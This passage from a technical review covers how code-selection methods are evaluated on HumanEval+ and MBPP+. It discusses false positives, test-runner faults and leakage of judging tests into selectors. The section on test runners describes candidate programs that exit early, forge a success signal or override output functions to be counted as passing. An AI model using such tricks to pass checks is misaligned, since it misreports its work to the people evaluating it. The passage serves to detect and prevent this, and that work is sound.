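EvalPlus then runs the candidate and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares their outputs. The outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 HumanEval reference solutions, because a faulty reference solution would produce faulty tests. Of the originals, 18 were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

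An added input exposes ChatGPT's program for HumanEval task 58 as a false positive. The task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but the order of the program's output depends on how Python stores a set. The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and normally puts a small whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8. One base input has the common elements 2, 3 and 4, which go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order. The added input has 6, 8 and 1 in both lists. The 8 goes into slot 0, so the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

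### Full and reduced suites

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per task, but the number varies widely. The median is 982.5, up from 7 in HumanEval, and the smallest suite has only 12 tests. For MBPP, *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a study that turns these benchmarks into ranking datasets, reports an average of 3.0 base tests and 108.5 "plus" tests per task. MBPP+ keeps 378 of the original 974 tasks.

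Large suites take time to run. With 64 candidates for each HumanEval task, the full suite requires about 8 million test runs. Liu and colleagues therefore also provide a reduced suite with 16.1 tests per task. They chose its tests by greedy set cover, which keeps adding the test that meets the most unmet requirements until the reduced suite meets all those that the full suite does. They used three kinds of requirement:

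- running the same branches of the reference solution
- detecting the same *mutants*, which are copies of the reference solution with one small deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`
- rejecting the same wrong programs written by other language models

The table shows how many tasks GPT-4 and ChatGPT each solved, with one greedily decoded program per task, on test suites chosen to meet different requirements. Every suite includes the base tests.

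| Tests | Average number per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen to cover branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen to detect mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen to reject other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Reduced suite (all three) | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The full suite lowered GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. Tests chosen only to cover branches lowered it by 2.4 points, so a suite can run every branch and still miss most of the errors. Tests that had caught other models' mistakes lowered it by 9.7 points.

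The full suite is safer than the reduced suite for judging selection. The reduced suite accepts three GPT-4 programs that the full suite rejects. Three tasks may not matter much when comparing models, but a selector that receives 64 candidates per task has many more chances to pick a program that only the full suite would reject.

### What the plus tests changed in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, all now old, and nearly every score was lower on the plus tests than on the base tests. The largest relative drop was 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. These maximum drops grew with k, but individual models followed different patterns. The table gives each model's base score, then its plus score.

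| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10.9 → 10.3 | 23.8 → 20.3 | 42.3 → 35.0 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.2 → 27.2 | 56.0 → 48.4 | 81.5 → 71.4 |
| ChatGPT | 69.4 → 62.5 | 88.6 → 82.1 | 94.0 → 91.1 |

With more samples, the drop in pass@k between the suites grew from 0.6 to 7.3 points for Vicuna and from 5.0 to 10.1 for CodeGen, but shrank from 6.9 to 2.9 for ChatGPT. Pass@k differs between the suites only when a draw contains a false positive but no correct program. For a weak model, drawing more samples often adds a false positive on a task it can't solve. ChatGPT wrote a correct program for most tasks within 100 attempts, so its false positives on those tasks didn't affect pass@100.

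Those false positives would still affect a selector, because it has to pick one program. In the example with ten candidates, pass@10 is 1.00 on both suites, but the reward model's Best-of-10 accuracy is 1.00 on the base tests and 0.00 on the plus tests. So a small drop in pass@k doesn't show that the base tests are good enough to judge a selector. The evaluator has to measure the selector's own accuracy on both suites.

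The plus tests also changed some rankings. With one greedy program per task, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2% on the base tests, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On the plus tests, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. These ranking changes are weaker evidence than the general fall in scores, because ChatGPT trailed Phind-CodeLlama by only six tasks on the plus tests and WizardCoder-CodeLlama by only two. The reversals disappear in the pass@1 figures averaged over many samples, where Phind-CodeLlama ranks above ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama below it on both suites.

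### Faults that remain

When a task statement leaves a special case open, the contract and the reference solution settle it, and adding more inputs doesn't make the statement clearer. For example, the program that failed the plus tests because it stopped with an error on an empty list was written for HumanEval task 149, which asks for a sorted list of the even-length strings. It might have passed if the contract had excluded empty lists.

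The EvalPlus maintainers have had to correct such decisions repeatedly. The version history lists fixes to HumanEval task 32 in three releases, and to tasks 0, 3, 9 and 148 in two each. In June 2024, the maintainers also improved the reference solutions for three MBPP+ tasks. The latest release is from October 2024.

Stroebl and colleagues excluded 14 HumanEval+ tasks and 29 MBPP+ tasks on which some programs passed the plus tests but failed the base tests. Either the added inputs miss an error that a base test catches, or the two suites differ on the right answer. They don't report which explanation applies.

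On the other 28 excluded MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the base tests failed the plus tests, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a number-comparison function that crashed on very large values. With 28 such tasks among the 378, even a perfect selector could score at most 92.6%.

The tasks have also been public since 2021, so models may have seen them and their solutions during training. According to the EvalPlus leaderboard notes, model providers are responsible for avoiding this, and training on similar data can affect results. Extra tests don't fix the problem, because a model that has memorised a correct solution will pass any valid test. They could expose only memorised solutions that are faulty, such as the original date checker that rejects the 31st of every month.

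### How much headroom is left

Strong models leave little for a selector to improve. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gave six models one attempt at each task. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 11 of the 378 MBPP tasks used in MBPP+, so a perfect selector could have raised its scores by at most 1.2 and 2.9 percentage points. The study doesn't specify which test suite it used, but its MBPP scores are so far above published MBPP+ scores that it probably used the base tests.

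Selection also cannot fix some of the remaining failures, because there is no correct program to pick if every candidate makes the same mistake. All six models failed HumanEval task 132, which asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, because they treated it as the more familiar problem of checking for balanced brackets.

Other sources give similar figures for HumanEval. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) used HumanEval-X, a version of the benchmark in several programming languages. On its Python tasks, the best single model scored 97.4%, and an ideal choice among several models' answers would have scored 99.6%. On MBPP, the figures were 86.2% and 93.4%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, puts frontier models at or above 95% on both benchmarks and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the data. Its recent figures are consensus estimates,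 which may partly explain why its MBPP figure is higher.

Scores on the plus tests are harder to find for the strongest models. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed ten models for HumanEval+, with Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning highest at 92.9%. That leaves 7.1 points of room for improvement, or about 12 tasks, some of which may be faulty. Wizwand lists 98.1% for the SketchVerify method, which would leave about three tasks. The highest of the 27 MBPP+ scores on LLM Reference in November 2026 was 83.1%. That leaves 16.9 points, or 9.5 if the 28 tasks that Stroebl and colleagues identified are still impossible to pass.

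Smaller models leave much more room for a selector to raise the score. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+ and between 46.0% and 71.2% on MBPP+. The two benchmarks can therefore still show differences between selectors that choose among such models' programs. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but Iyengar found that those mistakes are harder for the base tests to detect, so a gain measured on smaller models may not carry over.

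### Which tasks and which tests

A score labelled "MBPP" can refer to any of several sets of tasks:

| Number of tasks | Set |
|---|---|
| 974 | The complete original benchmark |
| 500 | Its official test set |
| 427 | The hand-checked ("sanitized") version |
| 257 | The test portion of the hand-checked version |
| 399 | MBPP+ version 0.1.0 |
| 378 | MBPP+ version 0.2.0 |

In the last change, EvalPlus removed 21 tasks, mainly because their original tests were wrong, and told users to expect scores about 4 points higher on both suites. Removing tasks that no model can pass is enough to produce such a rise. For example, a model that solves 70% of the 399 tasks, but none of the 21, scores 73.9% on the remaining 378. The leaderboard notes still list 399 tasks alongside version 0.2.0, so evaluators should report both the version and the number of tasks they ran.

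The name of the task set doesn't identify the tests either. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) used the 378 MBPP+ tasks but ran only the base tests. It labels the results as base-test scores and warns against comparing them with full MBPP+ scores. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the necessary details: EvalPlus 0.3.1, HumanEval+ 0.1.10 with 164 tasks, and MBPP+ 0.2.0 with 378. It also notes that a base-test score on the 378 tasks is not comparable with one on the official 500.

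A report on a selector should give the accuracy of random choice, Best-of-k accuracy and pass@k on both suites, all calculated from the same candidates. A program should count as correct by the plus tests only if it also passes the base tests. Otherwise, some programs would count as correct on the larger suite but wrong on the smaller one, like those on the 14 excluded HumanEval+ tasks. Requiring both means that a faulty base test will reject correct programs. The evaluator can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation without the affected tasks.

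### Time limits and false passes from the test runner

The original HumanEval software allows three seconds for all of a task's tests together, which is too short for a suite with hundreds of tests. Liu and colleagues instead limit each test to 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. Stroebl and colleagues raised the 200-millisecond minimum to one second. EvalScope, another evaluation program, allows 20 seconds per MBPP+ task by default. A slow but correct program can therefore pass in one set-up and fail in another, so a report should state the limit.

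Time limits also introduce random errors, because a program near the limit may fail when the computer is busy. If two selectors pick the same program and the evaluator runs it separately for each, one may get credit and the other may not. To avoid this, the evaluator can run every candidate once, save the results and look up each selector's picks.

The *test runner*, the software that runs programs on tests and records the results, can also record a pass for a program that has not passed the tests. If a runner executes the candidate and the tests as one program and treats a normal exit as success, a candidate that exits normally before the first test will count as correct. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes another fault, in an early version of the study's own runner. HumanEval's tests come inside a function, and the runner could define that function without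 calling it, so programs passed without being tested.

Fetanat's improved runner requires an explicit success signal after the tests finish, so a normal exit without the signal counts as a failure. Before the candidate starts, the runner also saves its own copy of the function that reports the result, in case the candidate changes Python's output functions. Fetanat checked the runner with 421 reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, and all of them passed. Programs that returned nothing, exited early or forged the success signal all failed. The study used the base tests, but the same checks work for the plus tests. The checks don't protect the computer from hostile code. That protection requires a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs. EvalScope recommends using one but runs code directly on the user's machine by default.

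A false pass can distort selection more than an ordinary evaluation. If one candidate in 100 falsely passes by exiting early, the average pass rate rises by only one percentage point. But a selector that uses the same faulty runner may pick that candidate because it appears to pass every test, and the judge will then count it as correct for the same reason.

Test runners can also reject correct programs. In the study that Fetanat re-examined, the scorer gave every program zero on eleven HumanEval tasks because it couldn't split their tests into separate checks. The MBPP prompts caused a larger error by omitting the name of the function that the tests call, so a correct function with a different name failed. When Fetanat added the names and sampled new programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

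### Comparing the gains on the two suites

The difference between a selector's gains on the base and plus tests shows how its choices affect the number of false positives. If a program must pass both suites to count as correct by the plus tests, the two accuracies differ by the share of picks that are false positives, for the selector and for random choice alike, so

base gain − plus gain = share of false positives among the selector's picks − share among random picks

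The table applies this to the ten candidates with k = 3. A random pick is a false positive 20% of the time. Selector A picks at random among candidates that pass the base tests, and selector B ranks the false positives last.

| Selector | Base gain | Plus gain | Difference | False positives among all picks | False positives among picks that pass the base tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 25.0 points | 10.0 points | +15.0 points | 35.0% | 41% |
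| A | 36.7 points | 24.4 points | +12.2 points | 32.2% | 33% |
| B | 23.3 points | 43.3 points | −20.0 points | 0% | 0% |

A selector can have a positive difference without preferring false positives to correct programs. Selector A treats the two alike, but it picks more of both than random choice does because it avoids programs that fail the base tests. The last column separates these effects by counting only programs that pass the base tests. Of the six candidates that pass, two (33%) are false positives, and A's picks have the same share. The reward model's share is 41%, so it favours false positives over correct programs.

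When AceCoder's smaller reward model picked among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs, its gain over random choice was 0.4 points larger on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. It therefore picked fewer false positives than random choice did, but the difference is less than one task.

The difference may be near zero because the candidates include few false positives for any selector to pick, as is likely with a strong model on easy tasks. It may also be near zero because the selector favours wrong programs that pass both suites and so don't affect the difference.

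A large difference can come from disputed cases as well as real bugs. A program that stops with an error on the empty list in task 149 counts as a false positive, just like one that returns numbers in the wrong order. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to read some of the picks that pass the base tests but fail the plus tests. Even then, it may remain unclear why a selector prefers false positives. Its training data may have had gaps similar to those in the base tests, or the selector may have used the base tests themselves.

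## Keeping the judging tests out of the selector

*Leakage* is a selector's use of information from the judging tests. A user would not have this information, so the measured gain may not carry over to real use. The selector can also repeat errors in the judging tests. If one of these tests requires the wrong output, a selector that runs it picks a program that produces that output, and the judging tests then count that program as correct.

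The table lists the main routes of leakage, from plain to subtle.

| Route | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting with all the judging tests | Best-of-k accuracy equals pass@k | Report the result as a ceiling |
| Selecting with some of the judging tests | The selector runs the benchmark's "first N tests" | Select with example tests or generated tests |
| Retrying until the judging tests pass | The hidden tests determine the number of attempts | Use generated tests to decide when to stop |
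| Showing judging tests in the prompt | The same input appears in the prompt and the judging suite | Remove it from one of them, or report scores with and without it |
| Borrowing the judging tests' inputs | The selector compares outputs on the benchmark's inputs | Generate inputs from the task statement |
| Training on the benchmark | The training data contain its tasks, solutions or tests | Train on other tasks and evaluate on newer ones |
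| Tuning on the benchmark | The settings and the final score come from the same tasks | Tune on separate tasks |

### Selecting with the benchmark's own tests

The hybrid selector of Orlanski and colleagues involves the first two routes. It filters candidates with tests, then picks either the most frequent remaining program or the one that the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model ranks highest. The table shows Best-of-64 accuracy for programs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model.

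| Benchmark tests used to select | HumanEval, most frequent | HumanEval, reward model | MBPP, most frequent | MBPP, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| First test | 87.6% | 86.0% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| First ten tests | 92.5% | 90.1% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| All tests | 96.0% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Orlanski and colleagues define a correct program as one that passes all of a task's tests, and the selector in the last row picks the program that passes the most of those tests. It therefore fails only if none of the 64 candidates is correct, so its accuracy equals pass@64, the highest any selector could reach. The 96.0% on HumanEval measures how often the candidates include a correct program, not how well a selection method chooses among them.

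The paper doesn't mention removing the ten filter tests before judging, and its definition of correctness includes them. Filtering with these tests raises the reward model's accuracy by 8.7 points on HumanEval, where the gap between its unaided score and the ceiling is 14.6 points, and by 16.9 points on MBPP, where the gap is 20.3. Most of these tasks have fewer than ten base tests, so if the software runs the base tests first, the filter usually includes all of them.

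The ten candidates from the earlier example show how such an overlap affects a comparison. Selector A picks at random among the candidates that pass the base tests. With three candidates, it scores 64.4% on the plus tests, which include the base tests, while random choice scores 40%. Now suppose that one of the four X programs fails a base test but passes all the added tests. If the evaluator removes the base tests from the judging suite, random choice's score rises to 50%. Selector A's score rises only to 65.3%, because nearly all its picks had already passed the removed tests. Its gain over random choice therefore falls from 24.4 to 15.3 points.

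The larger gain is real, since a program that fails a valid base test is wrong. But about nine of those points come from an error that only the shared tests detect, and a user without those tests would not get those points. With hundreds of added tests per task, few programs probably fail only the first ten, so removing those ten from the judging suite would probably change Orlanski and colleagues' HumanEval results very little. The more serious limitation is that most users don't have ten tests with reliable expected outputs.

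Orlanski and colleagues' design is reasonable for the question they set out to answer. They assume that a good test suite exists but takes too long to run on every candidate, and they measure how much accuracy is lost by using a faster check, so the full suite is the natural reference point. On CodeContests, they estimate that running all the tests costs $28 per 100,000 programs, compared with $1.30 to $2.40 for a filter followed by a reward model. They also found that random subsets of the tests rejected wrong programs about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of tests. A software project with a slow test suite could use these figures directly.

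For a user who has only a task statement, the relevant row is the one without benchmark tests, where the reward model scores 81.4% on HumanEval and choosing the most frequent program scores 84.2%. The MBPP row with one test may also be relevant, because the MBPP prompt in this study includes one test. If the row uses that same test, a user who wrote such a prompt could run it too.

### Retrying until the tests pass

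A system that revises its programs after seeing test results can benefit more from the judging tests than a filter can, because it can write new programs to fit the tests instead of only choosing among existing candidates. Its score can therefore exceed the pass@k of its first attempts.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies a system of this kind called ORPS. A language model writes several programs, receives the results of running them on tests, criticises its own reasoning and tries again, while the system keeps the most promising attempts. The tests can come from the model or from the benchmark. The paper adds "(w/ T)" to every result that uses the benchmark's tests, a simple practice that other researchers could adopt. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. LBPP is a newer benchmark of 162 harder problems. Best-of-N here means sampling several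 programs and choosing one by its results on generated tests.

| Method | LBPP | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, generated tests | 53.1% | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| ORPS, generated tests | 59.9% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| ORPS, benchmark tests | 77.8% | 96.3% | 94.9% |

On MBPP, ORPS scores 6.2 points below best-of-N with generated tests but 12 points above it with the benchmark's tests. A paper that reported only the result with the benchmark's tests would make ORPS look like a large improvement over best-of-N.

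Yu and colleagues conclude that the generated tests are fairly weak and that models can improve their programs substantially with better feedback. This is plausible, but the scores can't distinguish real improvements from programs that only fit the tests. On MBPP, a model's program could pass all three tests without solving the task. Running the final programs on the tests added in MBPP+ would show how often this happens.

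### Example tests in the prompt

A selector can use judging tests without running the benchmark's test file. Many HumanEval problem statements contain worked examples that also appear among the judging tests. A model that writes tests from such a statement can copy these examples, and the selector then runs them alongside the other generated tests.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by repeating CodeT's HumanEval experiment with the examples left in the problem statements. The table shows gains over a single program generated by greedy decoding.

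| Model | Greedy, examples removed | Greedy, examples kept | CodeT, examples removed | CodeT, examples kept | Gain, removed | Gain, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 31.7% | 44.5% | 58.6% | 11.0 | 26.9 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 34.8% | 50.2% | 60.4% | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 47.6% | 65.8% | 74.8% | 18.8 | 27.2 |

The examples hardly helped the models write a correct program on the first attempt, and two of the three models did worse. But the examples raised CodeT's accuracy by 9.0 to 14.1 points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the models copying real tests, and consider it essential to remove the examples. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because an example can also help a model understand the task and write better new tests. Judging the same picks without the copied tests would show how much of the increase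 remains.

Even when evaluators use published software, they need to check whether the prompt for generating tests includes the task's examples. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) runs the official CodeT implementation on HumanEval+ with up to 500 generated tests per task. The prompt contains each task's starter code, which in HumanEval normally includes the examples, and the appendix that describes the prompt doesn't mention removing them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping or removing the examples can change scores by ten points or more.

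MBPP prompts vary from study to study. Austin and colleagues' prompt contained all three base tests, including the one with 383, when their model wrote the program that recognised only 383 as a Woodall number. Shi and colleagues show the first test, mainly to tell the model what to call the function. In their main experiments, they include this test's expected output in the prompt, use its input to compare the candidates, and use the test as one of the three that judge the pick. Chen, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the prompts in the style of HumanEval, with a description and a function header that supplies the function's name, but no tests.

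Using examples is legitimate if a user would really supply them, as in programming competitions, where the statement usually includes some. But every selector in the comparison must then get the same examples. In another experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added one example to each task statement and used it to filter programs from code-davinci-002:

| Selector | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
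|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| CodeT without the filter | 47.3% | 3.2% |
| Example filter, then random choice | 43.6% | 9.9% |
| Example filter, then CodeT | 49.6% | 9.6% |

On CodeContests, the filter with CodeT scored 8.6 points above random choice, but the filter alone did slightly better. Without the third row, CodeT would seem responsible for the whole gain. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, CodeT added 6 points to the filter's score.

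### Inputs without expected outputs

Some selectors run the candidates on the judging tests' inputs but don't look at the expected outputs. Shi and colleagues' MBR-Exec does this to choose the program that agrees most with the others. They defend it by pointing out that valid inputs are often easier to obtain than correct outputs. This is true of some real tasks. For example, a company replacing an old program may have thousands of recorded inputs.

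However, the inputs in a judging suite are more valuable than ordinary inputs because they can expose hidden errors. For example, ChatGPT's program for finding the common elements of two lists differs from correct programs only on an added input. A selector that runs this input can separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones without knowing which answer is right. If the correct programs outnumber the others, it will choose a correct one. To do the same, a user would first have to think of such an input.

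*DOCE* openly assumes access to the inputs of the judging tests and notes that several earlier studies did the same. Its results on HumanEval, with 50 programs per task from CodeLlama-7B, show an unusual pattern:

| Selector | Base tests | Plus tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.1% | 30.2% | 3.9 |
| Filter on example tests | 70.0% | 59.7% | 10.3 |
| Agreement on judging inputs | 52.1% | 49.5% | 2.6 |
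| Filter, then agreement | 74.5% | 70.1% | 4.4 |
| Pass@50 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 6.2 |

Selection with the filter alone loses 10.3 points on the plus tests, as expected of a selector that accepts many false positives. When the selector also compares outputs on the judging inputs, it loses only 4.4 points and recovers 87% of the headroom on the plus tests. With programs from DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, the losses are 9.7 and 0.9 points. Comparing outputs on inputs from elsewhere might also remove false positives, but *DOCE* leaves testing generated inputs to future work.

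A selector may need only a few inputs from the judging tests. In *DOCE*, accuracy levelled off at about 20 tests per task on HumanEval+ and 5 on MBPP+, where 5 corresponds to the base tests plus about two added ones.

Generated inputs avoid this leak. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a selector that groups programs by their outputs on generated inputs and picks from the largest group. With code-davinci-002, it solved 55.1% of HumanEval tasks, 8.1 percentage points more than greedy decoding. This shows that agreement between programs can help even when the selector uses no inputs from the judging tests. The scores are not comparable with those in *DOCE*, which used different programs and models.

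### Training and tuning on the benchmark

A reward model can learn about the judging tests if its training pairs include programs for a benchmark task, labelled by that task's tests. It may then recognise similar programs instead of judging new ones. Orlanski and colleagues avoided this by training their reward models on CodeContests and mathematics word problems, and validating them on separate problems from the same two sources. They used HumanEval and MBPP only for evaluation.

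MBPP's official split into training and test tasks does not keep MBPP+ separate from the training data. EvalPlus took the MBPP+ tasks from the hand-checked version of MBPP, in which only 257 tasks belong to the official test set. At least 121 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks must therefore come from the parts that MBPP sets aside for training, validation or prompting. If a reward model was trained on the official training tasks, its training data may overlap with MBPP+, so its developers should compare task numbers before using MBPP+ to evaluate the model.

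Leakage can also occur before anyone trains the reward model, because its base language model may have been trained on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP appear in public training data. The effect on a measured gain depends on which model has seen the tasks. If the model that writes the programs has seen them, all candidates tend to be better, so random choice improves along with the selector, whereas only the selector benefits if the reward model or the model that writes the tests has seen them. A model that has memorized HumanEval's hidden tests could reproduce them even after the evaluator removes every example from the prompt. Generated tests with long or odd inputs that exactly match the hidden tests are a warning sign, but a match on a common input such as an empty list is weak evidence.

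Researchers can also leak information from the judging tests by choosing the settings that score best on them. For CodeT, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried removing duplicate programs, duplicate tests, both or neither. With code-cushman-001, the four versions scored between 42.2% and 46.9% on HumanEval. Removing only duplicate programs gave the best score there, but on MBPP the best version removed nothing. The researchers kept all duplicates in their main experiments, which gave 44.5% on HumanEval. Reporting the best version instead would have added 2.4 points through a choice that did not help on MBPP.

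Larger improvements are more likely to be real, even if their exact size is uncertain. *DOCE* chose its sampling temperature and number of candidates using CodeLlama-7B's results on the same benchmarks it reports. For CodeLlama-13B on HumanEval+, raising the temperature from 0.8 to the chosen 1.6 increased the accuracy of filtering followed by agreement from 69.2% to 76.1%. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because pass@50 rose by a similar amount and the temperature was chosen using a different model. But the tasks were the same, so only new tasks could show how well the setting carries over.

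### A split that works

To avoid these leaks, an evaluator can assign separate material to selecting, judging and tuning:

| Purpose | Material |
|---|---|
| Selecting | Example tests from the statement, available to every selector, and tests or inputs that a model generates from the statement |
| Judging | The base and plus tests, except those whose inputs appear in the statement |
| Tuning | Tasks that play no part in the final score |

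The evaluator should find the shared examples by comparing input values, because the same test can have different spacing or punctuation in the statement and the test file. Reporting accuracy on the complete suite is also useful. It measures correctness better, since a program that fails a valid example is wrong. The score without the examples shows whether the gain extends to other inputs.

A generated test may happen to match a judging test. If the model wrote it from the problem statement alone, the test should stay in both the selector and the judging suite, because a user's model could have written the same test. Removing every match from the judging suite would also mean judging each selector with a different suite, and the selector with the most thorough tests would be judged with the weakest one.

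On MBPP, this split requires the added tests from MBPP+ if the prompt shows all three base tests, because removing those three from the original suite leaves no tests to judge with. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task on average. A prompt with a function header and no tests avoids the overlap.

The simplest way to tune the selector is to choose all its settings on MBPP+, including the number of candidates, the prompts, any score threshold and the tie-breaking rule, then fix them and run the selector once on HumanEval+. If the two benchmarks are too different, the evaluator can split one of them at random, tune on the first half and judge on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each task then counts toward the final score only under settings tuned on the other half.

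To prevent accidents, the selector should also run on a machine or in a folder that doesn't contain the judging tests, and the evaluator should save the selector's picks before combining them with any judging results. Then an error such as sorting tied programs by whether they passed can't affect the choice. To measure Best-of-k accuracy over many draws, the evaluator should save the selector's score for every candidate, or its pick for every draw if a candidate's score depends on the others in the draw.

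## Comparing reward models and tests on equal terms

In most published comparisons, selectors that run generated tests have beaten reward models. But often the reward model was trained on preferences between answers to all kinds of requests, while the test-based selector used a model trained specifically to write tests. When both are trained for the task, the results are closer, and which does better depends on the tasks, the model that wrote the programs and how much computation each selector used.

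### Generated tests against general-purpose reward models

The 2025 CodeRM paper compares its method with a general-purpose reward model and with CodeT. CodeRM generates tests with CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write them, and selects among programs by counting how many tests each one passes. The table shows accuracy as measured by the plus tests.

| Selector | HumanEval+, programs from Llama 3 8B | MBPP+, programs from GPT-3.5 |
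|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| General-purpose reward model | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 69.9% |
| CodeRM-8B's tests | 72.0% | 76.0% |

CodeRM-8B's tests beat the reward model by more than 9 points on both benchmarks. Unlike the reward model, CodeRM-8B runs the programs, and it also uses a model trained to write tests. CodeT runs the programs without a specially trained test writer, and it beat the reward model by only about 3 points. Most of CodeRM's lead therefore probably came from the quality of its tests and not just from running programs. On MBPP+, both CodeT and the reward model did worse than random choice, so CodeT's lead there has no practical value.

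The selectors also used very different amounts of computation. CodeRM ran up to 100 tests per task, while a reward model reads each program once. Adding tests kept improving the selection, especially on hard problems, so some of CodeRM's accuracy depends on the extra computation.

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, compared selectors using fewer tests. They introduced UTGen, which trains a model to write tests that expose the bugs in a given program. The model reads each of ten candidate programs and writes three tests for it. The selector pools these tests, removes duplicates and returns the program that passes the most. They compared this selector with a general-purpose Skywork reward model, which also has 8 billion parameters and which they chose for its rank on a public leaderboard.

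The table shows the results on 158 HumanEval+ tasks and 375 MBPP+ tasks. The "ordinary tests" come from an untrained model given only the task. The "targeted tests" come from an untrained model that is also given the candidate program and writes tests meant to make that program fail.

| Selector | Llama 3 8B, HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B, MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP+ |
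|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled program | 54.4% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 65.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 60.8% | 59.5% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary tests | 61.4% | 58.9% | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| Targeted tests | 63.3% | 60.0% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| UTGen's tests | 65.1% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 70.1% |

With Llama's programs, UTGen's tests beat the reward model by 4.36 points on HumanEval+, or about seven tasks. Their lead was similar with Qwen's programs on the same benchmark and smaller on MBPP+. Prasad and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better judges than the reward model in all four settings, which is true of UTGen's tests but not of ordinary tests. Ordinary tests were two tasks behind the reward model on MBPP+ with Llama's programs.

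Training helps because a useful test needs both an input that exposes the bug and a correct expected output, and untrained models tend to achieve one at the expense of the other. Prasad and colleagues measured this on 170 MBPP+ programs with subtle bugs. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote ordinary tests, 26% of the inputs exposed the bug and 57% of the expected outputs were correct. When it wrote tests meant to break the program, 40% of the inputs exposed the bug, but only 41% of the outputs were correct. Training with UTGen raised these to 42% and 58%, but only one test in five met both requirements, compared with about one in seven without training.

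The comparison is fair in model size but not in computation. For each test input, the test writer generated the expected output eight times and kept the most common answer. A full set of 30 tests therefore required at least 240 generated answers per task, each with written reasoning, while the reward model scored ten programs. Prasad and colleagues also used part of the MBPP+ data to choose prompts and training checkpoints, which may have helped UTGen slightly on that benchmark.

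### Reward models trained on code

Some reward models are stronger than the Skywork model that UTGen outperformed. Zeng and colleagues compared AceCodeRM-7B with three general-purpose reward models, each choosing from 16 programs that Llama 3.1 8B generated per task. The last column averages nine sets of results from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench.

| Selector | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average |
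|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 62.2% | 54.8% | 40.9% |
| InternLM2-RM-8B | 55.5% | 54.0% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6% | 56.9% | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 67.1% | 53.4% | 42.5% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 70.7% | 64.3% | 47.7% |

Zeng and colleagues use greedy decoding as their baseline when they conclude that general-purpose reward models help little with code. Compared with random choice, the three general-purpose models gained about 1, 7 and 12 points on HumanEval+. Random choice scores 54.9% there in the paper's main results (the figure is again lower in the comparison of reward models). On MBPP+, random choice scores 54.5%, and only Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B did better, by 2.4 points.

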